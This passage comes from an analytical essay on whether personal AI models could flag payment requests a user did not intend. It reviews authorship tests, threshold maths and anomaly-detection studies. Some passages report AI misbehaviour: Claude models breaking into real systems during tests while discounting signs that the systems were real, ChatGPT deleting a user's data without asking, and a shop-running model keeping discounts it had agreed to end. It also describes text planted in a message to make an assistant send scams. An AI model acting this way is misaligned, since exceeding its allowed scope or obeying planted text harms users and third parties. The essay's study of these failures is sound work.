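The task also differs from a wallet's because the program always chose from a fixed list of people, which would not include a thief. Its texts were much longer than a typical payment request. Most importantly, even a perfect authorship test would fail to catch the fake bank call, because the user really did write the request.

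Authorship verification avoids the fixed list by testing only whether a particular person wrote a text. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LambdaG. The method replaces most topic words with their parts of speech, then compares the text's probability under a model of the person's grammar with its probability under models of a reference population. Each reference model learns from as many sentences as the personal one, so the amount of data doesn't favour either side. LambdaG did better overall than seven other methods on 12 collections of texts.

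The reference population has to suit the material. In a test on chat logs cited by Nini and colleagues, a related method was 92% accurate when the comparison texts were other people's chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, close to guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles.

A wallet could easily have the same problem. A personal model trained on the user's payment instructions will learn what payment instructions look like, and will give almost any of them a higher probability than a generic model trained on web pages does. A thief's instruction could then look like the user's just because it is a payment instruction. The developer could reduce this problem by fine-tuning the generic model on payment instructions from many other people.

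Fine-tuning a model for each person may not always be necessary. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses one model's probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another, and the method works better with larger models.

### Turning a score into a probability

A score of 6.9 doesn't mean that a request is 1,000 times more likely to be unwanted than wanted. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are unwanted. If b is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

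odds that the request is unwanted = b / (1 − b) × exp(score)

Suppose 5 requests in 10,000 are unwanted, so the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 1,999. A score of 6.9 multiplies these odds by 1,000, to about 1 to 2, so the request has about a one in three chance of being unwanted. This calculation assumes that unwanted requests look like those of the general population and that both models' probabilities are accurate.

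Raw scores usually make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) examined LambdaG's raw scores. On the scale forensic scientists use, a score of 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. Many raw scores were between 50 and 100, and the highest was above 3,300. The researchers think the scores are so high because LambdaG adds up the scores of all the tokens as if each were independent evidence. A habit that appears ten times is then counted ten times, although the later appearances add little new information.

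The usual remedy is calibration, in which a program learns how to shift and stretch the scores from cases with known answers:

calibrated score = α + β × raw score

For a wallet, these cases would have to include unwanted requests, and most users have very few of those. Barlow and colleagues propose simpler corrections that don't need such cases. One divides the score by the square root of the text's length in tokens. Another multiplies the score by the share of tokens that appear only once in the text. This second correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests, but the tests used documents ranging from tweets to academic papers, so it may not suit payment requests.

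### Why most flags may be wrong

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when unwanted requests are rare. If 5 of 10,000 requests are unwanted, a check with a 10% miss rate catches 4.5 of them on average, so most of its alarms would be false if it also flagged just 5 of the other 9,995.

| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted requests caught, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
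| Legitimate requests flagged | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 31% |

The general formula, with miss rate m and false alarm rate f, is

share of flags that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Someone who makes five requests a day would take about five and a half years to reach 10,000. At a 1% false alarm rate, they would see a false alarm about every 20 days, and only about one flag in 23 would be right. At 0.1%, they would see a false alarm about every 200 days.

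Getting from the first column to the second requires a better score, one that cuts false alarms tenfold while keeping the miss rate at 10%. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it increases the miss rate. If the miss rate rose to 40%, the check would catch three unwanted requests and about 23% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right with a 10% miss rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045%.

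### Choosing the threshold

A low share of correct flags can be acceptable if checking is cheap and a missed fraud is expensive. Let D be the cost of flagging a legitimate request and L the loss that a flag would prevent if the request is unwanted. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected loss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when

score > ln((1 − b) / b) + ln(D / L)

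The table uses the same base rate of 5 in 10,000 and invented costs.

| Request | Response to a flag | D | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 payment | Ask the user | £2 | £50 | 4.4 |
| £40,000 transfer | Ask the user | £2 | £40,000 | −2.3 |
| £40,000 transfer | Wait a day | £500 | £40,000 | 3.2 |

If the house purchase is a £40,000 deposit, its score of 0 is high enough for a question but too low to justify a delay that might make the buyer miss the completion date. If the transfer to the crypto exchange is for the same amount, its score of 6.9 is high enough for a delay. With these costs, the program asks about nearly every large transfer that isn't clearly typical of the user. This is close to the simple rule for large transfers that Buterin already wants.

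A flag doesn't always prevent the loss. For example, the victim of a fake bank call may confirm the payment when asked. If a question stops only half of unwanted transfers, L is half as large and the threshold rises by ln 2, or about 0.7. The base rate of unwanted requests also varies between kinds of request. If they are a tenth as common as the developer assumed, the threshold should be 2.3 higher.

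Developers who don't know the base rate or trust the calibration can set the false alarm rate directly. They can score a set of past legitimate requests that they kept out of the personal model's training, and count how many scored at least as high as the new one. This gives a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of past requests with an equal or higher score) / (1 + number of past requests)

Flagging every request with p at or below 0.01 keeps the false alarm rate at 1% or less, as long as new legitimate requests resemble the past ones. It doesn't control the miss rate. With 200 past requests, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a 0.1% false alarm rate needs at least 999 past requests.

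*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) describes how to combine several scores using conformal p-values while limiting false alarms. A wallet could combine surprisal with the two-model score this way, since surprisal can catch a request that is equally rare for everyone. Flagging every request that fails either test at the 1% level could instead nearly double the false alarm rate.

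A test's false alarm rate may differ between groups. Smirnov set an AI-text detector's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, but the detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native English speakers. Similarly, a wallet with one threshold for everyone could flag 1% of requests overall and still stop a large share of one trader's payments.

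## How well do models flag unusual requests in experiments and in use?

To test Buterin's claim directly, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on one person's records, give it a mixture of requests that the person did and didn't want, and count its misses and false alarms. No study appears to have done this. Huang and colleagues trained one model per author, but only to identify who wrote a text, and Shaikh and colleagues trained one per phone user, but only to predict the user's next action. The evidence on flagging comes from related problems, such as detecting faults in computer logs, strange scenes on the road and employees who steal data.

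### Unusual text and computer logs

*AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether generic models can pick out unusual text without training for the task. The researchers took five collections of news articles, film reviews and text messages, and treated one category in each, such as spam, as the anomaly. The models scored each text for how anomalous it seemed. The prompt always named the normal categories, and in one of the two versions of the test it also named the anomalous one. The researchers compared the models with 18 conventional detectors trained on normal examples.

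The table gives AUROC, the share of pairs that a detector ranks the right way round.

| Collection | GPT-4o, told only what is normal | GPT-4o, also told what the anomaly is | Best conventional detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BBC News | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| N24 News | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| SMS Spam | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

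GPT-4o beat the best conventional detector on all five collections when the prompt named the anomaly, but on only two when it didn't. The second comparison puts GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, because the last column shows the best of 18 detectors for each collection. It is still the more relevant comparison for a personal model, which has data on its user's normal behaviour but not on future frauds.

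GPT-4o detected spam in text messages much better when the prompt mentioned spam. Without that information, it ranked about one in five pairs of spam and ordinary messages the wrong way round. With it, AUPRC, which averages the share of flags that are right over different thresholds, rose from 0.56 to 0.90. Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio also detected spam in text messages poorly.

Longer descriptions of the normal categories were not a reliable substitute. When GPT-4o used descriptions it had written itself, its AUROC on N24 News rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but its AUPRC on text messages fell from 0.56 to 0.48. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write extra normal examples for conventional detectors that had little training data. These examples improved some detectors and made others worse, so a developer couldn't rely on them to supplement a new user's short history.

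Four of the five best conventional detectors used a language model, but only to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simpler program then looked for outliers among the lists. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) benchmarks this approach on news, social media and scientific papers. The approach would probably suit a phone better than asking a large model about every request.

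Computer logs give clearer evidence about fine-tuning. Studies of logs usually report an F1 score, which combines the miss rate, m, with the share of flags that are right, p:

F1 = 2p(1 − m) / (p + 1 − m)

*LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) compared several methods on four public collections of logs, using a score on which a perfect detector gets 100%. GPT-4 scored 81% to 88% when prompted without examples. A random forest, a much simpler program that combines many decision trees, scored 86% to 95% after training on labelled logs. The best of the small fine-tuned language models scored 95% to 99%.

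GPT-4 did best when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels for one collection and a more detailed prompt, it scored 89%, compared with 71% for the random forest and 82% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models overtook it at about 25% of the labels. GPT-4 also cost $8.40 per thousand judgements and took almost a second for each, which would be too much for a busy server but trivial for someone making five payments a day. A more serious problem for a wallet is that the prompted models did poorly on unusual numbers, such as odd memory readings, so an ordinary spending limit may catch an extra zero more reliably.

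Li, Wang and Lu (2026) give enough detail in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* to calculate miss rates. They trained models on earlier logs and tested them on later ones, as a wallet's developers would have to. The table compares a LoRA adapter with a prompt that contains no examples.

| Source of the logs | Miss rate, prompt only | Flags that were right, prompt only | Miss rate, fine-tuned | Flags that were right, fine-tuned |
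|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L supercomputer | 50% | 78% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| Hadoop file system | 14% | 51% | 1.6% | 99.5% |
| Thunderbird supercomputer | 63% | 65% | 0.05% | 96% |

The prompted results leave out replies that were neither "normal" nor "abnormal", so the true figures may be worse. The study used small and mostly old models, including Llama 2, which partly explains why its prompted scores are so far below Patel's.

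Fine-tuning could also fail without a user noticing. The smallest version of GPT-2 in the study missed 95% of the anomalies in the Thunderbird logs, while the next size up missed less than 1%. About 96% of the smallest model's flags were correct, so a user who checked only those flags would have thought it very accurate.

The results show that training on one system's records can teach a model what is normal for that system. But this is easier than judging a person's payments, because the fine-tuned models had labelled faults to learn from, which few wallet users could supply, and a supercomputer has no intentions that its log might fail to reflect.

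### Odd scenes for robots and cars

A self-driving car may correctly recognise a stop sign that is only a picture on a billboard. It needs something like common sense to know that it should drive on. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) built such scenes in a driving simulator for *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They also built scenes with trucks carrying traffic lights, and with objects such as an elephant in the next lane. A vision program listed what was in the camera's view, and text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, judged whether anything in the list might confuse the car.

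| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8% | 22% |
| Language model with a perfect list of objects | 0% | 8% |
| Detector of uncertain predictions | 70% | 7% |
| Detector of unfamiliar-looking images | 52% | 21% |

Lenient scoring lowered the miss rates. The model checked the scene twice a second, and a single flag while the odd object was in view counted as a success. The conventional detectors still missed most of the anomalies under similar conditions, because they flag unfamiliar images or uncertain predictions, and a stop sign on a billboard produces neither.

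Ordinary traffic lights caused most of the language model's false alarms. Much of the problem came from the vision program, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. A wallet's model would also need an accurate description of what a transaction does.

The ranking reversed when the task was to notice the vision program's own mistakes. The language model caught 9% of them with a false alarm rate of 42%, while the detector of uncertain predictions caught 80% with a false alarm rate of 46%.

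A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the extra objects that people thought might confuse the robot, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16% of the harmless ones. Its warnings were less useful for predicting the robot's actual failures, partly because the robot failed about 30% of the time with no extra object present.

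Real photographs were harder for models. *CAVE* (2025), by Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, used 361 pictures from Reddit forums about confusing, annoying or unsafe sights, 309 of which contained something odd. Eight models had to describe what was wrong in each picture. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 57% when a prompt led it through several steps. Some errors came from misreading the picture, as when GPT-4o reported a missing chair although every place had one.

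When the researchers then told the models what was odd in each picture and asked why, 81% to 91% of the explanations were right. The models usually had the relevant knowledge but often failed to notice where it applied, much like the models that recommended walking to the car wash. They did better on severe and surprising oddities, which is encouraging for a security check. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may notice more.

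A strange scene doesn't always call for a strange response, just as an unusual payment isn't always unwanted. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its test, which uses 235 computer-generated video clips of a car responding well or badly to something unusual. For example, the car should drive past a stop sign painted on a billboard, but it shouldn't drive over a fire hose in use.

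Their monitor first has a model watch part of the clip, without seeing how it ends, and predict whether a sensible driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did. The researchers compared the method with a model that simply watched the clip and judged the car's behaviour.

| Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the video directly | 46% (51 of 110) | 7% (9 of 125) |
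| Predict the right action, then compare | 23% (25 of 110) | 12% (15 of 125) |

Predicting first halved the misses but added six false alarms. The clips came from only 15 types of scene, so the improvement is less certain than if each clip had shown a different type. In a close variant of the method, half of all the errors came from one type of scene, a mural painted on the road.

That variant missed 5 of the 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but 21 of the 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. The comparison step was almost always correct, so most of the difficulty was in working out what the scene required.

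A wallet could copy the two steps. Before seeing a request, the model would read the user's recent messages and predict what sort of payment they might make, then compare the request with that prediction. Several weeks of emails about a house would lead it to expect a large deposit, so it would allow one. The median time of 47 seconds per clip is acceptable for a house deposit, though far too slow for a moving car. However, Shaikh and colleagues found that models rarely predict a person's next actions correctly, so the wallet would have to allow any payment that fits the context, which could include one made by an attacker who has read the same emails.

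### Employees and stolen accounts

Companies already monitor for employees who steal data and outsiders who use stolen passwords. Some of their software learns what is normal for each person, which makes it more like Buterin's personal model.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested programs that learn which computers and services each person normally uses, then flag anything new and any unusually large volume of activity. The programs contain no language model, so the study tests only whether a personal baseline helps.

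On CERT, a widely used set of synthetic company records, the personal baselines caught 89% of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining several weak signals before raising an alarm cut false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but the share of insiders caught fell to about 46%.

Canale then tried real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which a team of testers had posed as attackers. The baselines flagged new combinations of person and computer 32,000 times a day, because legitimate users kept logging in to machines they hadn't used before. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only one method found any of the testers' activity, and its single correct alert covered 19 of the 169 cases.

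This is partly because the records contained only logins, with no information linking people to their devices or their work. A wallet that can check only whether an address is new has the same problem.

Real data of this kind are scarce because companies rarely share records of their employees' activity. *Chimera* tries to address this shortage by using teams of language-model agents to simulate both honest and malicious employees. According to the paper, existing synthetic data often lack realistic behaviour and context. A good score on synthetic records may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a real office, as Canale's results suggest.

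Canale also tested language models as a second check on alerts. The test simulated a company of 200 people and included 73 attacks. A program combined suspicious signals into alerts, and a model read each alert along with up to 25 of the events that led to it. The model could dismiss the alert or pass it to a human analyst.

| Method | Miss rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 47% | 32.7 |
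| Program and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 2.7 |
| Program and Gemini 4 | 63% | 3.3 |
| Program and Gemini 4 with tools to investigate | 59% | 9.3 |

Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the program had caught. No model cited an event that was absent from its input, so invented evidence didn't cause these misses. Removing the tables that describe people, devices and services raised Flash-Lite's miss rate from 70% to 79%.

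Limiting which alerts the model could dismiss worked better. Canale sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 judge the rest. In three simulated periods, this version cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any detected attacks. In three new periods, it lost 4 of 128 detected attacks. The simulations contain about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would see, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in practice.

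Unfamiliar attacks were a much bigger problem. The complete system missed 83% of them, compared with 12% of the kinds of attack Canale had used to adjust its rules. Scams change, so testing a wallet's check on last year's frauds could make it look far better than it is.

Extra training sometimes made models worse at flagging attacks. Canale fine-tuned a small model on labelled alerts, and it then wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. He then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good verdicts, and the figure rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the rise, because it favoured dismissing an alert whenever the chance of an attack seemed lower than 40%. A wallet trained on its user's annoyance at false alarms could also become more likely to dismiss real attacks.

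Other researchers have fine-tuned language models directly on activity records. One version of *DMFI* (2025), a system for detecting insider threats, fine-tunes two copies of the same model, one on normal activity and one on abnormal activity, and scores the difference between their responses. This is close to the ideal test in the previous section, which compares a model of unwanted requests with a model of wanted ones. But the two models represent normal and abnormal activity in general, not one employee's habits, and training them requires examples of abnormal activity.

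Song and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing Buterin's claim directly. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), they turned records of users' behaviour into ordinary language and fine-tuned a model on them in two stages. The first stage taught the model general patterns of behaviour. The second used data about particular users so that the model could distinguish harmless departures from a person's habits from real threats.

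The model reached an F1 score of 0.894 on a version of the CERT data. *OrgForge-IT* calls this the strongest result its authors know of on that version. If the model raised as many false alarms as it missed threats, it would have missed about 11% of the threats, and about 11% of its flags would have been wrong. The result is promising for two-stage training, but the data are synthetic, and the score alone doesn't show how much the second, personal stage contributed.

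The goal also differs from a wallet's. An employee who copies secret files usually means to copy them, but the employer objects. The model has to detect behaviour that is unusual for the employee and harmful to someone else, whereas a wallet has to detect requests that its owner doesn't want. A stolen account is more like the wallet's case, because the real owner wants none of what the thief does.

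*OrgForge-IT*, a newer synthetic benchmark, tests models without fine-tuning them. Some of its attacks develop over several days, such as an employee hoarding data for three days in a row, or an attacker building trust before following up. Frauds against individuals can also take weeks, and a model that sees one payment at a time would miss the pattern.

### Scams and other cases from use

Buterin reports one informal test in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He asked an assistant running on his computer to send what was evidently a scam email. The model refused the first time, but the second time it prepared the email with a warning to "reconsider before sending this email". The software around the model would in any case have required his confirmation before sending anything to another person.

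The test shows that a model small enough to run on a laptop can recognise at least one scam. It doesn't measure how often the model misses scams or flags legitimate messages, because it used one scam message and no legitimate ones, and the model's response changed between the two attempts. Buterin expects future attacks to be more sophisticated.

The test also didn't show whether the model could recognise what Buterin wanted. He typed the request himself and, for the test, wanted the model to try to send the email. The model flagged the request because the email looked like a scam. A generic model can make that judgement about what is proper without knowing what is normal for Buterin. In the attack that worries him, text planted in an incoming message would make the assistant send scams to his contacts. A check on propriety and a check on his intent would both flag those emails.

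OpenAI has tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset. They then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, without a list of faults to look for. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

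In one case, a user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the wording could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a program that deleted whole rows, without first asking which the user meant or including a backup, and the user lost all their data. This is the gap between intent and behaviour that Buterin wants to close. But the reviewing model detected the problem only because the user complained afterwards, whereas a payment check has to work before the money is sent.

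In another case, ChatGPT first advised a user against asking someone for money, then wrote a polished message asking that person for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The reviewers found the conversation because the user seemed distressed, and they might have missed a calm scammer. Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

More capable models were better reviewers on a test set labelled by experts. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than the earlier o3, which beat o1, and its severity estimates were closer to the experts'. This is better evidence of progress than the individual cases, although problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary use. A wallet could use the same method to learn from payments that users later regretted or tried to reverse.

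AI systems sometimes receive requests that hardly anyone would take seriously. In a video that spread widely in 2025, a customer at a Taco Bell drive-through asked the restaurant's AI order-taker for 18,000 cups of water, and the order seems to have crashed the system. Any adult would have known that the customer didn't want the water. A rule limiting orders to, say, 50 cups would also have flagged the request, so a language model is not always the simplest way to add common sense.

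### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A model can also recognise that something is wrong and keep doing it. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

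In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools ran the shop more successfully. They still showed interest in a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee told them that American law bans trade in onion futures. The models lacked or overlooked this fact, and a better-informed check might have supplied it. The discount was a different kind of failure, because Claude had already accepted the relevant fact but changed its behaviour only briefly.

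The consequences were more serious in the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

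The models had evidence of something abnormal, but an instruction seemed to explain it away. If everything is a simulation, a system that looks real is just a good imitation. The fake bank caller's story also explains away the unusual transfer, and a personal model might accept that story no matter how unusual it would otherwise rate the transfer.

The models also had a task to finish, and stopping would have meant failing at it. A model that only checks payments would not have this reason to ignore a warning sign, but it could still give the sign too little weight. The models that reviewed Canale's alerts had no task to finish either, and they still dismissed attacks despite having the evidence.

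## What does text leave out about common sense and preferences?

The shop model that considered an illegal onion contract could have found the relevant law in writing, but much of common sense is harder to find in text because people seldom write down what everyone already knows.

### Things too obvious to mention

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Writers mentioned someone being late about 15 times as often as someone being on time. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

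Gordon and Van Durme say that text omits obvious facts because people leave out what their readers can work out for themselves and write about what others will find interesting. Obvious facts still show up indirectly. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a complaint such as "I paid the invoice without ringing the supplier first" implies that careful people ring first.

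The same bias can mislead people who rely on what others say. Kauf and colleagues cite research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflect the poor information they get from sighted people's descriptions.

Early language models exaggerated the frequency of rare events even more than their training text did. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three models' estimates with statistics on how often Americans do various things in a lifetime. The models' estimates were more accurate than word counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking. But the models overestimated the frequency of rare events such as dying, and all three were less accurate overall than word counts. When asked what happened after a man received a parking ticket, GPT-2 sometimes answered that he was arrested. A wallet's model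 with this fault would greatly overestimate how often fraud occurs.

### What scale and pictures have changed

Larger models have overcome some of this bias. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", because writers rarely mention a banana's usual colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the colour of 198 objects that have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that most often appeared next to the object's name in books was right 44% of the time, and small models did no better. The largest GPT-3 model scored 82%, and Google's largest PaLM model 81%.

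Those scores came from prompts with five worked examples. Without the examples, GPT-3 scored 71% and PaLM 53%. The models evidently had knowledge that they didn't use when asked the questions alone.

Models that learn from pictures can miss the same things as models that learn from text, because the pictures usually come with captions, and people write captions with the same habits. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that in a collection of two billion web images, only about one caption in a thousand describes where things are in relation to each other, and about one in a thousand mentions what is absent. They also tested 32 versions of an image model with different amounts of training and data. Larger versions were only slightly better at recognising what an object is not. On the same test, GPT-4o scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing,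 and OpenAI's o1 scored 65%. Both date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that scale helps with colours because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can combine many scattered mentions. Scale doesn't help with everything, they suggest, because situations such as "before a game" and "before an exam" look so different that examples of one help little with the other. Absences matter in payments too. The main difference between a fraudulent invoice and a real one may be that nobody rang the supplier to check it, and people rarely write about a call they didn't make until something goes wrong.

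Text also conveys some kinds of experience better than others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models learned a lot about emotions from language alone but much less about the senses and movement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models and found that the models ground the meaning of abstract concepts quite differently from people. For a payment check, knowledge of emotions is probably more useful than knowledge of touch, since worry and urgency often drive bad decisions.

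### Whose common sense a model learns

The people who write most of the training text are not representative of humanity. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested how much this matters. Strimling had also led the American study in which models predicted social norms well. The new study used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and asked four models to estimate each society's average rating.

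For each scenario, the researchers compared how widely the models' estimates and the real averages varied between societies:

compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates / standard deviation of the survey averages

A value of 1 would mean that the model's estimates differed between societies by the right amount. The four models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so their estimates made societies look much more alike than they are. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences that involve vulgarity.

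When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its US estimates. But these ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, so the default "person" in these models resembles the models' estimate of an American. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used broader questions about values and found that a model's "typical person" belonged with Catholic Europe, which is a different default but still a Western one.

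About 70% of the people in the 90-society survey were students, and the samples were not nationally representative, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Prompts in local languages helped a little. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

A developer could tell the model where the user lives, but the wording affects how much this helps. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between models' answers and those of real survey respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's initial distance was 0.343. Stating the user's country reduced it by only 0.007, while asking how a person from that country would answer reduced it by 0.073. Two other models showed a similar pattern, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two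 wordings worked about equally well.

In many communities, members of a savings club pay into a shared pot each month and take turns receiving it. A model with a mostly American standard of normal behaviour might flag every one of these ordinary payments as unusual.

### What post-training removes

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that post-training makes models underestimate disagreement between people, but they had no base models to compare. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model through its training. At each stage, the model read short descriptions of people in 12 countries and predicted their answers to World Values Survey questions. The last column of the table shows the spread of the model's answers divided by the spread of the real answers, so 1 is ideal.

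| Model | Answers predicted correctly | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After the first stage of post-training | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After all three stages | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| After two stages, then fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The base model's answers varied somewhat too much. The first stage of post-training, in which a model copies example answers, halved the spread and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning on other survey answers made the model more accurate, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the real spread. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't restore the variety. On a separate test, mixing in answers from a model without this training raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62.

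Later stages of post-training can narrow a model's answers through a different mechanism. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for training a model to earn a reward r while staying close to the base model:

P(answer) ∝ P_base(answer) × exp(β × r)

The number β sets how strongly the reward changes the probability of each answer. Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability, and raters like the first slightly more, so its reward is 0.1 higher. If β is 10, the first answer becomes e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the second. If β is 50, it becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable, so the model almost always chooses the answer that raters only slightly preferred.

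Dierking and colleagues then trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and at recognising which answer that side would favour. This would be a serious problem for a wallet, because describing the user's values in a prompt can't help much if the model no longer recognises what follows from them. The training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary assistants should lose less. Some extra training on recognising both sides restored much of the lost ability.

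Other comparisons mostly had similar results. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, though the average difference was small. Among Qwen models, the difference grew with each generation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, models picked the same option more than 94% of the time when their choices should have been evenly spread. But *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that post-training brought the open model OLMo-2's answers closer to the responses in one survey and moved them further from those in two others.

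The narrowing is also partly reversible. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes post-training designed to keep a wide range of answers. Models trained this way usually matched base models at adapting to information in the prompt, and their probabilities were the most reliable in 9 of 15 comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), training on the spread of opinions about politics or Covid also improved a model's match with opinions about trust in institutions, but training on answers from a game show made a model worse at stories and jokes.

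These results support Branwen's plan to build a personal model from one with as much variety as possible, because a model that can no longer represent an unusual outlook is a poor starting point for someone who has one.

### What a person writes, chooses and would endorse

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. People also have reflective preferences, meaning what they would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think.

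Suppose a user tells a friend every January that they will save more, then orders takeaways four nights a week. If they saw how much they spent on takeaways in a year, they would want to halve it. Training a personal model on their messages and payments makes it more likely to predict both the promise and the takeaways. But the user has never added up the cost, so the training data doesn't include their preference for halving it.

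More of the same data may not help, because a purchase the user regretted counts the same in fine-tuning as one they were glad of. The model can learn the difference only if the user leaves some sign of regret, such as a complaint, a cancellation or a message saying "I should never have bought that", and in many cases they leave none.

In the fake bank call, the victim says they want the transfer and then confirms it, so their stated and revealed preferences both favour sending the money. Only their reflective preference is against it. Buterin describes intent as something the user can't easily access, which seems closest to reflective preference, the kind that a record of behaviour captures least well.

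An online essay, *The Cave Allegory Revisited*, compares a language model to a blind oracle that overhears conversations and tries to predict the next syllable. The oracle learns about the outside world because this helps it predict, but it learns the speakers' habits more easily because it is closer to the speakers than to the world they talk about. A personal model may likewise learn how its user talks about money long before it learns how much the user can afford to lose.

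### Preferences that change, vary or don't exist yet

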